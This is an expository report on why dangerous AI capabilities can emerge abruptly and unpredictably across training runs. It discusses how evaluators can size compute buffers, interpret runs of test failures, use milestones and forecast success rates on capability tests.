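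Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They did this 80 times with the 500-million-parameter model for each proportion of exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions in the mix, nearly all the models scored about zero. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25 percent, which is the level of random guessing. With more than 20 percent exam questions, all the models reached roughly that level. The loss on the exam questions also split into groups at the 10 percent mix, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak.

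This is stronger evidence about randomness than about dangerous knowledge, because the models that scored zero had failed to learn the answer format, and an evaluator might get around that with a better prompt. But in a separate experiment on English grammar, the networks that scored high and those that scored zero had learned different rules. Small networks had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions, which requires moving the main verb's auxiliary rather than the first one in the sentence. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent but some scored zero, so the outcome of a single run was harder to predict at the larger size.

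### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

If skills arrive suddenly, the smoothness of the overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model learns a large number of separate skills, which they called quanta, and that it either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills help with many predictions and others with few. If the model learns the most useful ones first, and the k-th skill matters for a share of tokens

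p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

then the loss after learning n skills is approximately

loss(n) ≈ a + c × n^−α

where a is the loss that would remain if the model had every skill, and c is a constant. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows the familiar power law. Each skill still arrives all at once, but it affects so few tokens that nobody can see the step.

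We can estimate the size of that step for Pythia, for which Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. Under their theoretical model, the thousandth most useful skill would matter for about one token in 22,000. If learning it cut the loss on those tokens by 5, enough to raise the probability of the right answer from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, the average loss would fall by about 0.0002. A developer that tracks effective compute by the loss on a test set would not notice the drop.

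The researchers demonstrated the mechanism with an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language, where the researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings, the tables that represent tokens as numbers). The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The researchers suggested that most tokens draw on many skills at once, which would combine several small jumps into a gradual improvement.

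That explanation is hard to refute because it can fit both sharp and gradual curves. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of their sharp drops could have been noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model is good at predicting how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Researchers still build on the model. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for models that run short of new text.

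In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give more direct evidence of hidden jumps. They trained a network of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then grouped the output digits by how their loss changed over time. This separated the digit positions but did not show when the network learned to carry a one. They then split each change in loss into contributions from the different directions in which the parameters had moved. Grouping by these contributions produced some groups made up almost entirely of sums that needed carrying. About a third of the groups found this way showed a sudden gain after the ordinary loss curve had flattened, while none of the groups based on the ordinary loss did. Even the loss on a single token can therefore hide a jump if that token depends on more than one skill.

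### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

A developer might hope to predict such gains from the loss, even if the gains aren't visible in the loss itself. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and math word problems in each language) they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

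Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks using the probability of the correct option, and the flat stretch remained. The Brier score improved during that stretch, but this doesn't necessarily show steady progress, because a model can improve its Brier score on four-option questions without learning any answers. Suppose it always gives the first option 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. Its average Brier score, summed over the four options, is 1.02. If it learns to give every option 25 percent, the score improves to 0.75, but its answers are still no better than guesses. The Brier scores in the study did not get better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Evaluators should therefore check that a Brier score is better than a model would get by giving every option equal probability before they treat an improvement as early warning.

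These curves show a bend more than a jump, because the scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. This leaves room for a trigger if a developer tests soon after the bend. Other developers cannot simply reuse the 2.2 figure, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

Later work supports the link between loss and ability under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same loss had the same capabilities if the training data stayed the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changed. In an artificial recall task, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that abilities appeared at similar losses across model sizes, except that one ability appeared at a somewhat higher loss in the smallest model. However, *Weight Decay Improves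 Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training, and found that some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks. Sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse.

In the randomness experiments, the reset Qwen models had very similar losses on their training text, but their scores on the exam questions fell into separate groups. Du's benchmarks mix many subjects and skills, so differences between runs on any one skill could cancel out. A loss threshold may therefore predict fairly well when a broad ability will begin to appear, but poorly when a narrow skill will appear in a particular run.

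### How far the results carry to frontier models

Almost all the evidence for abrupt and random learning comes from models far smaller than those that companies test for dangerous capabilities. The Pythia experiments stop at 410 million parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues said it was an open question whether their findings would hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. They also tested only tasks that every frontier model can do. Since larger models learned these skills earlier and more reliably, randomness might fade with scale.

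That argument works for old skills but not for new ones. A 410-million-parameter model copies reliably because copying is easy for it. Some difficult part of a cyberattack may be as hard for a frontier model as copying is for a 31-million-parameter model. Nobody has shown this directly, because it would require training a frontier model many times. Even sets of ten runs are rare above a billion parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such set at 7 billion parameters, but its makers have not released the intermediate checkpoints.

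A better reason to expect dangerous abilities to grow gradually is that designing a weapon or breaking into a network takes many skills, and a model is unlikely to learn them all at once. If each new skill makes some more attacks possible, success will rise in small steps. But if every attack needs all the skills, success can jump when the model learns the last one, as in the 20-step break-in. The small-model results make such a jump plausible, but they don't show how often real tasks have this structure.

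### What a negative test can establish

A test shows what one checkpoint can do with the elicitation the evaluators used, but developers sometimes treat the result as evidence about every model trained with that much compute. If the model from one run fails the test, up to 95 percent of runs with equal compute could still produce a model that passes, because a failure would then happen one time in twenty, the usual limit for ruling something out. Ten failures in ten independent runs would lower that limit to about 26 percent. Companies can't afford ten frontier runs, so they should test the model from every new run instead of assuming it matches an earlier one. Anthropic's first policy required a test after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months, so a model retrained with the same effective compute as the last one would have needed a test only because of the three-month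 rule.

Small changes in training data can also alter when skills appear. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data and then on ordinary text, with the artificial data equal to 0.3 to 1.6 percent of the text. Some skills tended to appear earlier as a result, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently appear earlier. The experiment covered only four random seeds.

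Randomness also affects where a developer should measure its buffer from. Suppose a score of 30 percent in the invented table above is dangerous. The most common result passes that level at 8 units of compute, but one run in ten reaches it at 1 unit. A sixfold buffer measured back from the most common result would put the trigger at about 1.3 units, when one run in ten would already be dangerous. A cautious developer would measure from the earliest run it considers plausible, which requires a wider buffer than a single smooth curve suggests.

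Broad averages reveal little of these differences. Across the fifty Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, with two clear outliers. But when they compared individual answers from two runs of the same size, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Some of that disagreement is probably due to weak models guessing, but a developer who looks only at the average would miss any real differences in skill too.

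The order in which skills appear is more regular than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders), and usually learned the parts before the combination. If models learn dangerous tasks the same way, a developer could test for the components and treat a model's learning the last few as a warning. The developer could not predict from the order alone how much more training the full task would take.

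## Converting a jump into a distance in effective compute

To size a buffer, a developer needs to know how much effective compute lies between the first test result it would act on and the capability it is worried about. The developer can calculate that distance from a curve of success rate against effective compute, if it knows the curve's shape and can detect low rates of success. The calculation is the same whether or not people call the ability emergent.

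### From slope to distance

Researchers often use a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, rises fastest around 50 percent and levels off near 100. If x is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute and x₅₀ is the point where the model succeeds half the time, then

success(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₅₀)))

A larger slope k makes the rise sharper. The distance from a success rate q to a higher rate d, in decades (factors of ten), is

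distance = [ln(d/(1 − d)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / k

As the success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, the odds of success grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so with slope k the rise takes 4.39/k decades (factors of ten) of compute. This is a 157-fold increase in compute for a slope of 2 and less than eightfold for a slope of 5. If tests are spaced at 4x intervals in compute, or 0.60 decades, the whole rise can occur between two tests when the slope is above about 7.3.

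The lower half of the curve matters most for a buffer. If the danger level is 50 percent success and the trigger is 10 percent, they are only 2.20/k decades apart, so a 6x buffer (0.78 decades) requires a slope k of 2.8 or less. With a trigger of 1 percent, the slope can be as high as 5.9.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose with a slope of about 8 between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The slope averaged 3.4 between 13 and 175 billion, but it could have been much steeper over part of that range. No single logistic curve fits both figures, so a developer can't safely apply the slope from one part of a curve to another.

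### A 50-step task

A variation on the 20-step break-in shows how much compute the rise in completed attempts can span. In this version, an agent has to complete 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It makes a mistake on 10 percent of steps at first, and this error rate halves with every 4x of effective compute. At C times the starting compute, the error rate per step is therefore 0.1/√C, and the chance of completing the attempt is (1 − 0.1/√C)^50.

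| Effective compute | Error per step | Success on the 50-step task | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 4x | 5% | 8% | 55% |
| 16x | 2.5% | 28% | 96% |
| 64x | 1.25% | 53% | over 99% |
| 256x | 0.6% | 73% | over 99% |

The agent's success rate rises from 0.5 percent to more than 50 percent in three intervals, and from 8 to 53 percent in two. If the danger level is 50 percent, the agent reaches it at about 53x effective compute.

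This curve is lopsided. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes about 11x more effective compute, but going from 50 to 90 percent takes about 43x. A developer that fitted a logistic curve to the full rise would get a slope of about 1.65 and expect going from 10 to 50 percent to take 21x, about twice the true multiple.

As with longer answers under exact match, adding steps delays the rise without making it steeper. If the error rate is proportional to C^−b, then the compute needed to go from success rate q to success rate d grows by a factor of roughly

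(ln q / ln d)^(1/b)

where b is one half in this example. The width therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the errors fall. For the rise from 10 to 90 percent to fit inside one 4x interval, the error rate would have to fall about 21-fold in that interval instead of halving.

### What a run of failures can establish

So far the developer has known the true success rate. If it has only a run of n failures to go on, the highest success rate a that is still compatible with them at 95 percent confidence is

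a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. On the 50-step curve, a model with that success rate needs only 3.8x more effective compute to reach the danger level. A developer that tests at every 4x increase could therefore see ten failures out of ten and still have a dangerous model before the next test. A hundred failures out of a hundred lower the limit to 3 percent, at which the model needs about 24x more effective compute to reach the danger level.

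Anthropic's original 4x interval, with its 1.5x allowance for training during the tests, requires a distance of 6x. On this curve, 16 straight failures are enough to establish that distance, but the number of failures needed depends heavily on the danger level. If a 10 percent success rate is already dangerous, ten straight failures can't rule out that the model has reached it, and a hundred establish a distance of only 2.3x. The developer would need about 1,030 to establish 6x.

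A trigger based on few runs also fires at an unpredictable point. Suppose the developer acts on any success in ten runs and tests at 1x, 4x, 16x and 64x. The first success might come at 1x, a factor of 53 below the danger level, or at 16x, a factor of 3.3 below it. There is a 1.6 percent chance that none of the three tests below the danger level produces a success. If the developer instead waits for five successes in ten runs, the test at 16x has only a 12 percent chance of triggering action, and the model has passed the danger level by the next test at 64x.

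### Where the assumptions can fail

These distances assume that errors at different steps are independent, that the developer knows the curve, and that repeated runs are independent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how well step accuracy predicts success on long tasks. If a model has constant accuracy p per step and never corrects its mistakes, it should complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 99 percent accuracy, it should have an even chance of completing 69 steps. The researchers gave seven models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total of the words' numbers. Five models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one fell below 50 percent on the whole task within 15 turns.

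Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. The models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers confirmed by inserting wrong answers into the history. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this second problem, so a developer that extrapolates from models with the weakness could be surprised by one without it. On a disk puzzle, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the error rate per step from a random sample of steps and found that it stayed stable as the puzzle grew. The error rate per step can therefore be nearly constant, but a developer has to check this at several task lengths.

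Self-correction can change the result even more. An agent that makes mistakes on 10 percent of steps completes the 50-step task 0.5 percent of the time. If it learns to notice and repair four out of five mistakes, only 2 percent of steps end in an uncorrected error, and it succeeds 36 percent of the time. An evaluator who tracked only how often the agent made mistakes, and not how often it repaired them, would see no change.

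The assumed rate of improvement matters just as much. If the error per step fell to a quarter with each 4x of compute, instead of to a half, a hundred failures would imply that the model needs only 4.9x as much compute to reach 50 percent success, compared with 24x on the original curve. The developer can't tell from the failures alone which curve the model is on.

Repeated runs of a model on the same task are often far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, mostly in software. If success depended only on the model and task length, with each run independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Much of the difference may arise because some tasks are harder or easier than their length suggests, so a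 model almost always or almost never solves them. Ten failures on one such task are good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about similar ones.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried several statistical models on its own data, one of which has a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. With that correlation, ten failures on one task are compatible with an average success rate of up to 37 percent on similar tasks, compared with 26 percent if the runs were independent. For a hundred failures, the limit rises from 3 percent to 13 percent, and the distance to the danger level on the 50-step curve shrinks from 24x to 8.6x. If the developer wants to know about the whole class of tasks, spreading the runs over many tasks would be better than repeating one.

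The failures also apply only to the test's conditions. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute during a test changes its measured capability. A hundred failures under a tight limit are therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can run the agent for longer would also fail.

### How steep measured curves are

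METR's data also give an idea of how wide success curves are for real agents. METR gives each task a length t, the time a skilled person needs for it, and fits a curve for each model:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. So h has to grow 9- to 17-fold for success on a task of fixed length to rise from 10 to 50 percent.

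At the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured, this would take about 22 to 28 months. Progress has since been faster, and Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months, which cuts the range to about 14 to 18 months. A developer testing every three months would still get at least four rounds of tests in that time. To express the distance in effective compute, the developer would also need to know how the horizon grows with compute. If the horizon grew in proportion to compute, a 9-fold increase would require 9 times the compute, but if it only doubled each time compute quadrupled, the same increase would require 81 times the compute.

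These widths are probably too wide for a single dangerous task, because averaging over tasks flattens the curve. For example, if five tasks each go from 10 to 90 percent success within a 4x increase in compute, and reach 50 percent at 1x, 4x, 16x, 64x and 256x, their average score rises from 10 to 90 percent over a 256x increase. A developer looking only at the average would see slow progress, even though each task went from rare to reliable success within 4x.

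Moss found signs of this in METR's data by allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80 percent horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length but 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got much longer horizons for randomly chosen tasks. The statistician suggested that Moss's approach counted errors in the estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty.

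A related dispute concerns whether an agent's risk of failing changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the risk is constant per minute of human working time. This predicts an 80 percent horizon about one third as long as the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had measured a quarter to a sixth. Several analysts, later including Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that this can't be inferred from the curve of success rate against task length, because a mix of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same shape.

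Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. The chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run does if each task is either always or never solved, and the square of that chance if tasks of the same length are all equally hard. Zhao used where the data fall between these extremes to estimate how success changes with length at a fixed task difficulty, and found no model with clear evidence of declining risk. In Zhao's statistical model, success on a given task falls more steeply with length than average success across tasks does. These results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, but they are another reason not to size a buffer from the average curve alone.

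Even the average slope is hard to estimate. METR tested how sensitive its fit was by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, but the estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Removing a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve much steeper. A developer whose model occasionally fails trivial tasks could therefore overestimate the width of the curve and how much warning the developer would get.

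### Moving the trigger to easier tasks

A developer that can't detect low success rates on the dangerous task can test an easier version. Under the assumptions of the 50-step example, a model reaches 50 percent success on a 20-step task with about one-sixth of the effective compute it needs to reach 50 percent on the 50-step task, and on a 10-step task with about 1/24. A 50 percent trigger, which Anthropic used in 2023 for its autonomy tasks, can therefore leave a wide buffer if the test tasks are sufficiently easier than the dangerous one.

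Shorter tasks are not always easier for a model, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty directly from which models solved which tasks, and found that it hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, so a trigger based on 3-minute tasks would give little warning of success on 30-minute tasks.

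Milestones are another way to make a task easier. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 that evaluators divide a task into ordered parts, start the agent at the beginning of each part as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If the 50-step task has five parts of ten steps, a model that succeeds at each part half the time completes the whole task about 3 percent of the time. Ten full runs would have only a 27 percent chance of including a success. Ten runs of each part would involve no more steps than ten full runs and would produce about 25 successes in 50 attempts.

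Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked such estimates against actual success rates in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the one before, such as writing a program and using its output in the next program. Agents based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted each full task and each milestone 100 times. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on one of the ten tasks when success required submitting every intermediate answer in order as well as the final one, and on seven when only the final answer counted. In the latter case, the milestone method consistently underestimated the true rate.

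The agents had found routes that the milestones did not allow for. In one problem, the researchers expected a speed in kilometers per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. Real attackers care about the final result, so the second way of counting is the relevant one for safety. Underestimating a model is also a bad error to make, because the developer will act too late.

The largest relative error was on the hardest task, the kind milestones are meant for. The estimate was 0.1 percent, but the agent got the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs. Few of its attempts at the first milestone had succeeded, and the poor quality of those solutions hurt the later attempts that started from them. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent. On the 50-step curve, going from 0.1 to 3 percent takes about 3.6x the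 effective compute, which is most of a 4x interval.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a method in which an expert picks the first useful action from a list of possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model gives them. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the model's first suggestion is always right, each step gets a probability of one half, so the estimate for 50 steps is less than one in a quadrillion. The resulting estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the true rates.

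Milestones can also make a model look too capable, because they show how to divide up the problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that could solve all the milestones of a math problem but not the problem itself. On one set of problems, giving the model the correct list of milestones raised the share of successful attempts from 10 to 38 percent. This error is safer for a developer because the trigger fires early, but the developer may then pause training unnecessarily.

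### What failed milestones say about many attempts

Even if an agent also fails every milestone, testing the milestones can still put a much lower upper limit on its success rate than testing only the whole task. If the agent fails the full task in all forty attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. If the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each, the limit for completing all four in a row is about 0.006 percent at the same confidence.

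That low figure can be misleading if an attacker gets many tries. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used a record of this kind, which Phuong and colleagues had published for two early Gemini models, to work out how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 percent. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, because it can then retry a failed milestone without repeating the ones it has passed.

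Many real tasks allow progress to be saved. For example, someone who has broken into one computer can usually keep that access while trying to reach the next. The limit of 10 is therefore often more realistic, and a developer that assumed a full reset would overstate its evidence more than eighteenfold.

Both figures hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone and its chance of passing one never rises above the rate in the tests, whatever happened earlier. A shared cause can break the second condition. If one target in twenty is so poorly secured that both steps of an attack always succeed, and both always fail on the rest, each step succeeds 5 percent of the time when an evaluator tests it on fresh targets. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25 percent, but the whole attack succeeds 5 percent of the time.

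### When the curve is too steep for the test

A developer can avoid the problems of milestones by running the full task more times. The number of runs can be very large when each one takes little compute. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, a certain failure occurred 8 times in 100,000 runs at one checkpoint. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs would show no failures about 96 percent of the time.

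The number of runs a developer needs depends on the slope. The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed to place a model at least 6x below the danger level with 95 percent confidence, assuming a logistic curve, a danger level of 50 percent and independent runs.

| Slope | Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% | Failures needed to show a 6x distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 157x | 16 |
| 3 | 29x | 33 |
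| 5 | 7.6x | 149 |
| 7.3 | 4x | 880 |
| 10 | 2.8x | about 7,200 |
| 15 | 2x | about 350,000 |

The larger numbers are rough because they depend on the far lower end of the curve, where a developer rarely has data. They still show why a steep curve does not by itself rule out a 6x buffer. With GPT-3's slope of about 8 on part of the addition curve, a developer would need roughly 1,700 failures, which is easy for three-digit sums.

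If a network break-in takes an agent several hours, 1,700 runs could be impractical. The developer would then have to rely on easier tasks, test more often, or set the trigger much further from the danger level. Both abilities could fit the definition of emergence, with the same slope and the same long stretch of failures, but the developer could safely use a much smaller buffer for the sums than for the break-in.

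## Forecasting the next checkpoint from earlier models

A developer that could reliably predict the next checkpoint's success rate would need a smaller buffer between the trigger level and the danger level. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated a forecast as grounds for action. A forecast can replace part of the buffer only if it reaches at least as far as the next test. Under Anthropic's first policy, that distance was 4x in effective compute, or 6x with the allowance for training during the tests. The forecast also has to work for a task that existing models almost always fail.

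The direction of a forecasting error matters as well as its size. A developer that expects a dangerous ability too early runs tests or pauses unnecessarily, while one that expects it too late trains past the safety threshold before it expects to reach it.

### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasts of test scores go through the loss. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a way of cleaning training text, uses two steps to compare datasets without training a large model on each. The first step fits a power law to the final losses of small models, where C is training compute:

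loss(C) = E + A × C^−α

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second step fits an S-curve that turns loss into accuracy, typically of this form:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(k(loss − L₀)))

The floor g is the score from guessing, and L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between g and a perfect score. The forecaster puts the larger model's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

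The first step can work over much more than 6x. *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026) fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. That is a gap of about 60x in compute if the training data grows in proportion to the model. The prediction depended on tuning the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Testing 16 combinations of settings per model size was not enough to fit a reliable law, and an accurate one required 256. Independent fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it.

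The second step is weaker, because small models may carry almost no information about where the S-curve rises. Suppose g is 25 percent, k is 10 and L₀ is 2.0. Models with losses of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 then score 25.2, 25.5 and 26.3 percent. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone moves a score by about two points, so these three scores look the same as guessing. But a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 62.5 percent.

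Forecasts work well once models have left this flat stretch. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss. Its average error was under 3 percentage points on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, slightly more than the 6x a developer needs. But the fit included only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses a proxy score in place of the loss, and in one example it predicts a checkpoint at 18 times the compute with an error of about one point. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that takes a model's past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens as input. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic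 scaling laws.

An error of 3 percentage points is more serious when the success rate is low. On the 50-step curve from the previous section, going from 1 to 4 percent success takes about twice the effective compute. A developer that forecast 1 percent and got 4 would have used up a factor of two in effective compute from its buffer without knowing it.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Published successes may also overstate how many tasks are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks that another group had used to study these laws. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

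The 61 percent figure is not the share of forecasts that would cause overshoot, because it includes scores that fall as models grow, which make forecasting harder but are rarely dangerous. Breakthroughs are dangerous, and so are scores that dip before they rise, since the dip could reassure a developer. The count also comes from one collection of models, and Lourie and colleagues found that the same task can behave differently in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one experiment appeared to show no trend because its models' losses were too close together.

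The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Two training datasets gave the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but one looked much better than the other when loss was measured on computer code. A developer that changes its training data between generations therefore can't assume that the old conversion from loss to score still holds.

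Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that these tend to rise with compute, as the correct option's probability does. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1 percent and the most likely wrong option 0.5 percent, with the rest going to text outside the options. A larger model gives them 2 and 3 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. The researchers suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately on each question, but left open whether anyone could do this accurately.

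A developer can avoid this problem by using tasks without answer options, as most dangerous-capability tests of agents do. It then faces the opposite problem, a score that stays at zero.

### Measuring success rates near zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with zeros by sampling far more answers. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law, the success rate should follow

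success(N) = exp(−c × N^−α)

where N is the number of parameters. In other words, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor each time the model grows by the same factor.

Suppose a developer's model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model with 6x the compute succeeds once in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the success rate has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 0.6 times its earlier value. If each further 6x increase in compute multiplies it by 0.6 again, it will fall to 4.1 for the next model, which will succeed 1.6 percent of the time, and the model after that will succeed 8.3 percent of the time. A test with ten attempts per model would probably have recorded only failures for the first three models.

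Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on programming problems and two other tasks. They fitted a separate curve to each problem where they could. For problems that the small models had hardly ever solved, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

| Task | Predicted success | Actual success |
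|---|---|---|
| Programming, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming, second model series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05 percent, comes from the first row. The last prediction was 19 percent too high. For safety purposes, all four errors are small, and three are on the cautious side. However, the gap in compute was also small. The researchers trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count, and going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters increased it only about 2.6x.

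Results on a different set of eight tasks were less reassuring. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. In the example above, if the second step multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.4 instead of 0.6, the model would succeed 6.3 percent of the time, four times the forecast. On the other three tasks, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves.

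Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula. Growth in such a chain slows because the hardest step comes to dominate. They proposed that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a problem, and that one that improves faster with scale eventually overtakes the others. This explanation fitted the curves better, but they described their check of it as superficial. If they are right, a developer could fit the early part of a curve perfectly and still miss the mechanism that takes over later.

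The other obstacle is the amount of sampling required. Sampling 100,000 short answers is feasible, but 100,000 attempts at a one-hour agent task would take more than eleven years of agent time. The 2023 experiments also used models with at most 2.4 billion parameters. The newer methods cover larger gaps in compute, but the direct accuracy fits work only when scores are already clearly above chance, so they do not replace PassUntil for rare successes.

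### Bringing a jump forward by fine-tuning

Another way to see past a flat score is to give a small model extra training on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes the jump appear at a higher loss, in other words in a weaker model, and that more training examples move it further. They described the score by a flat line with a bend:

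score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

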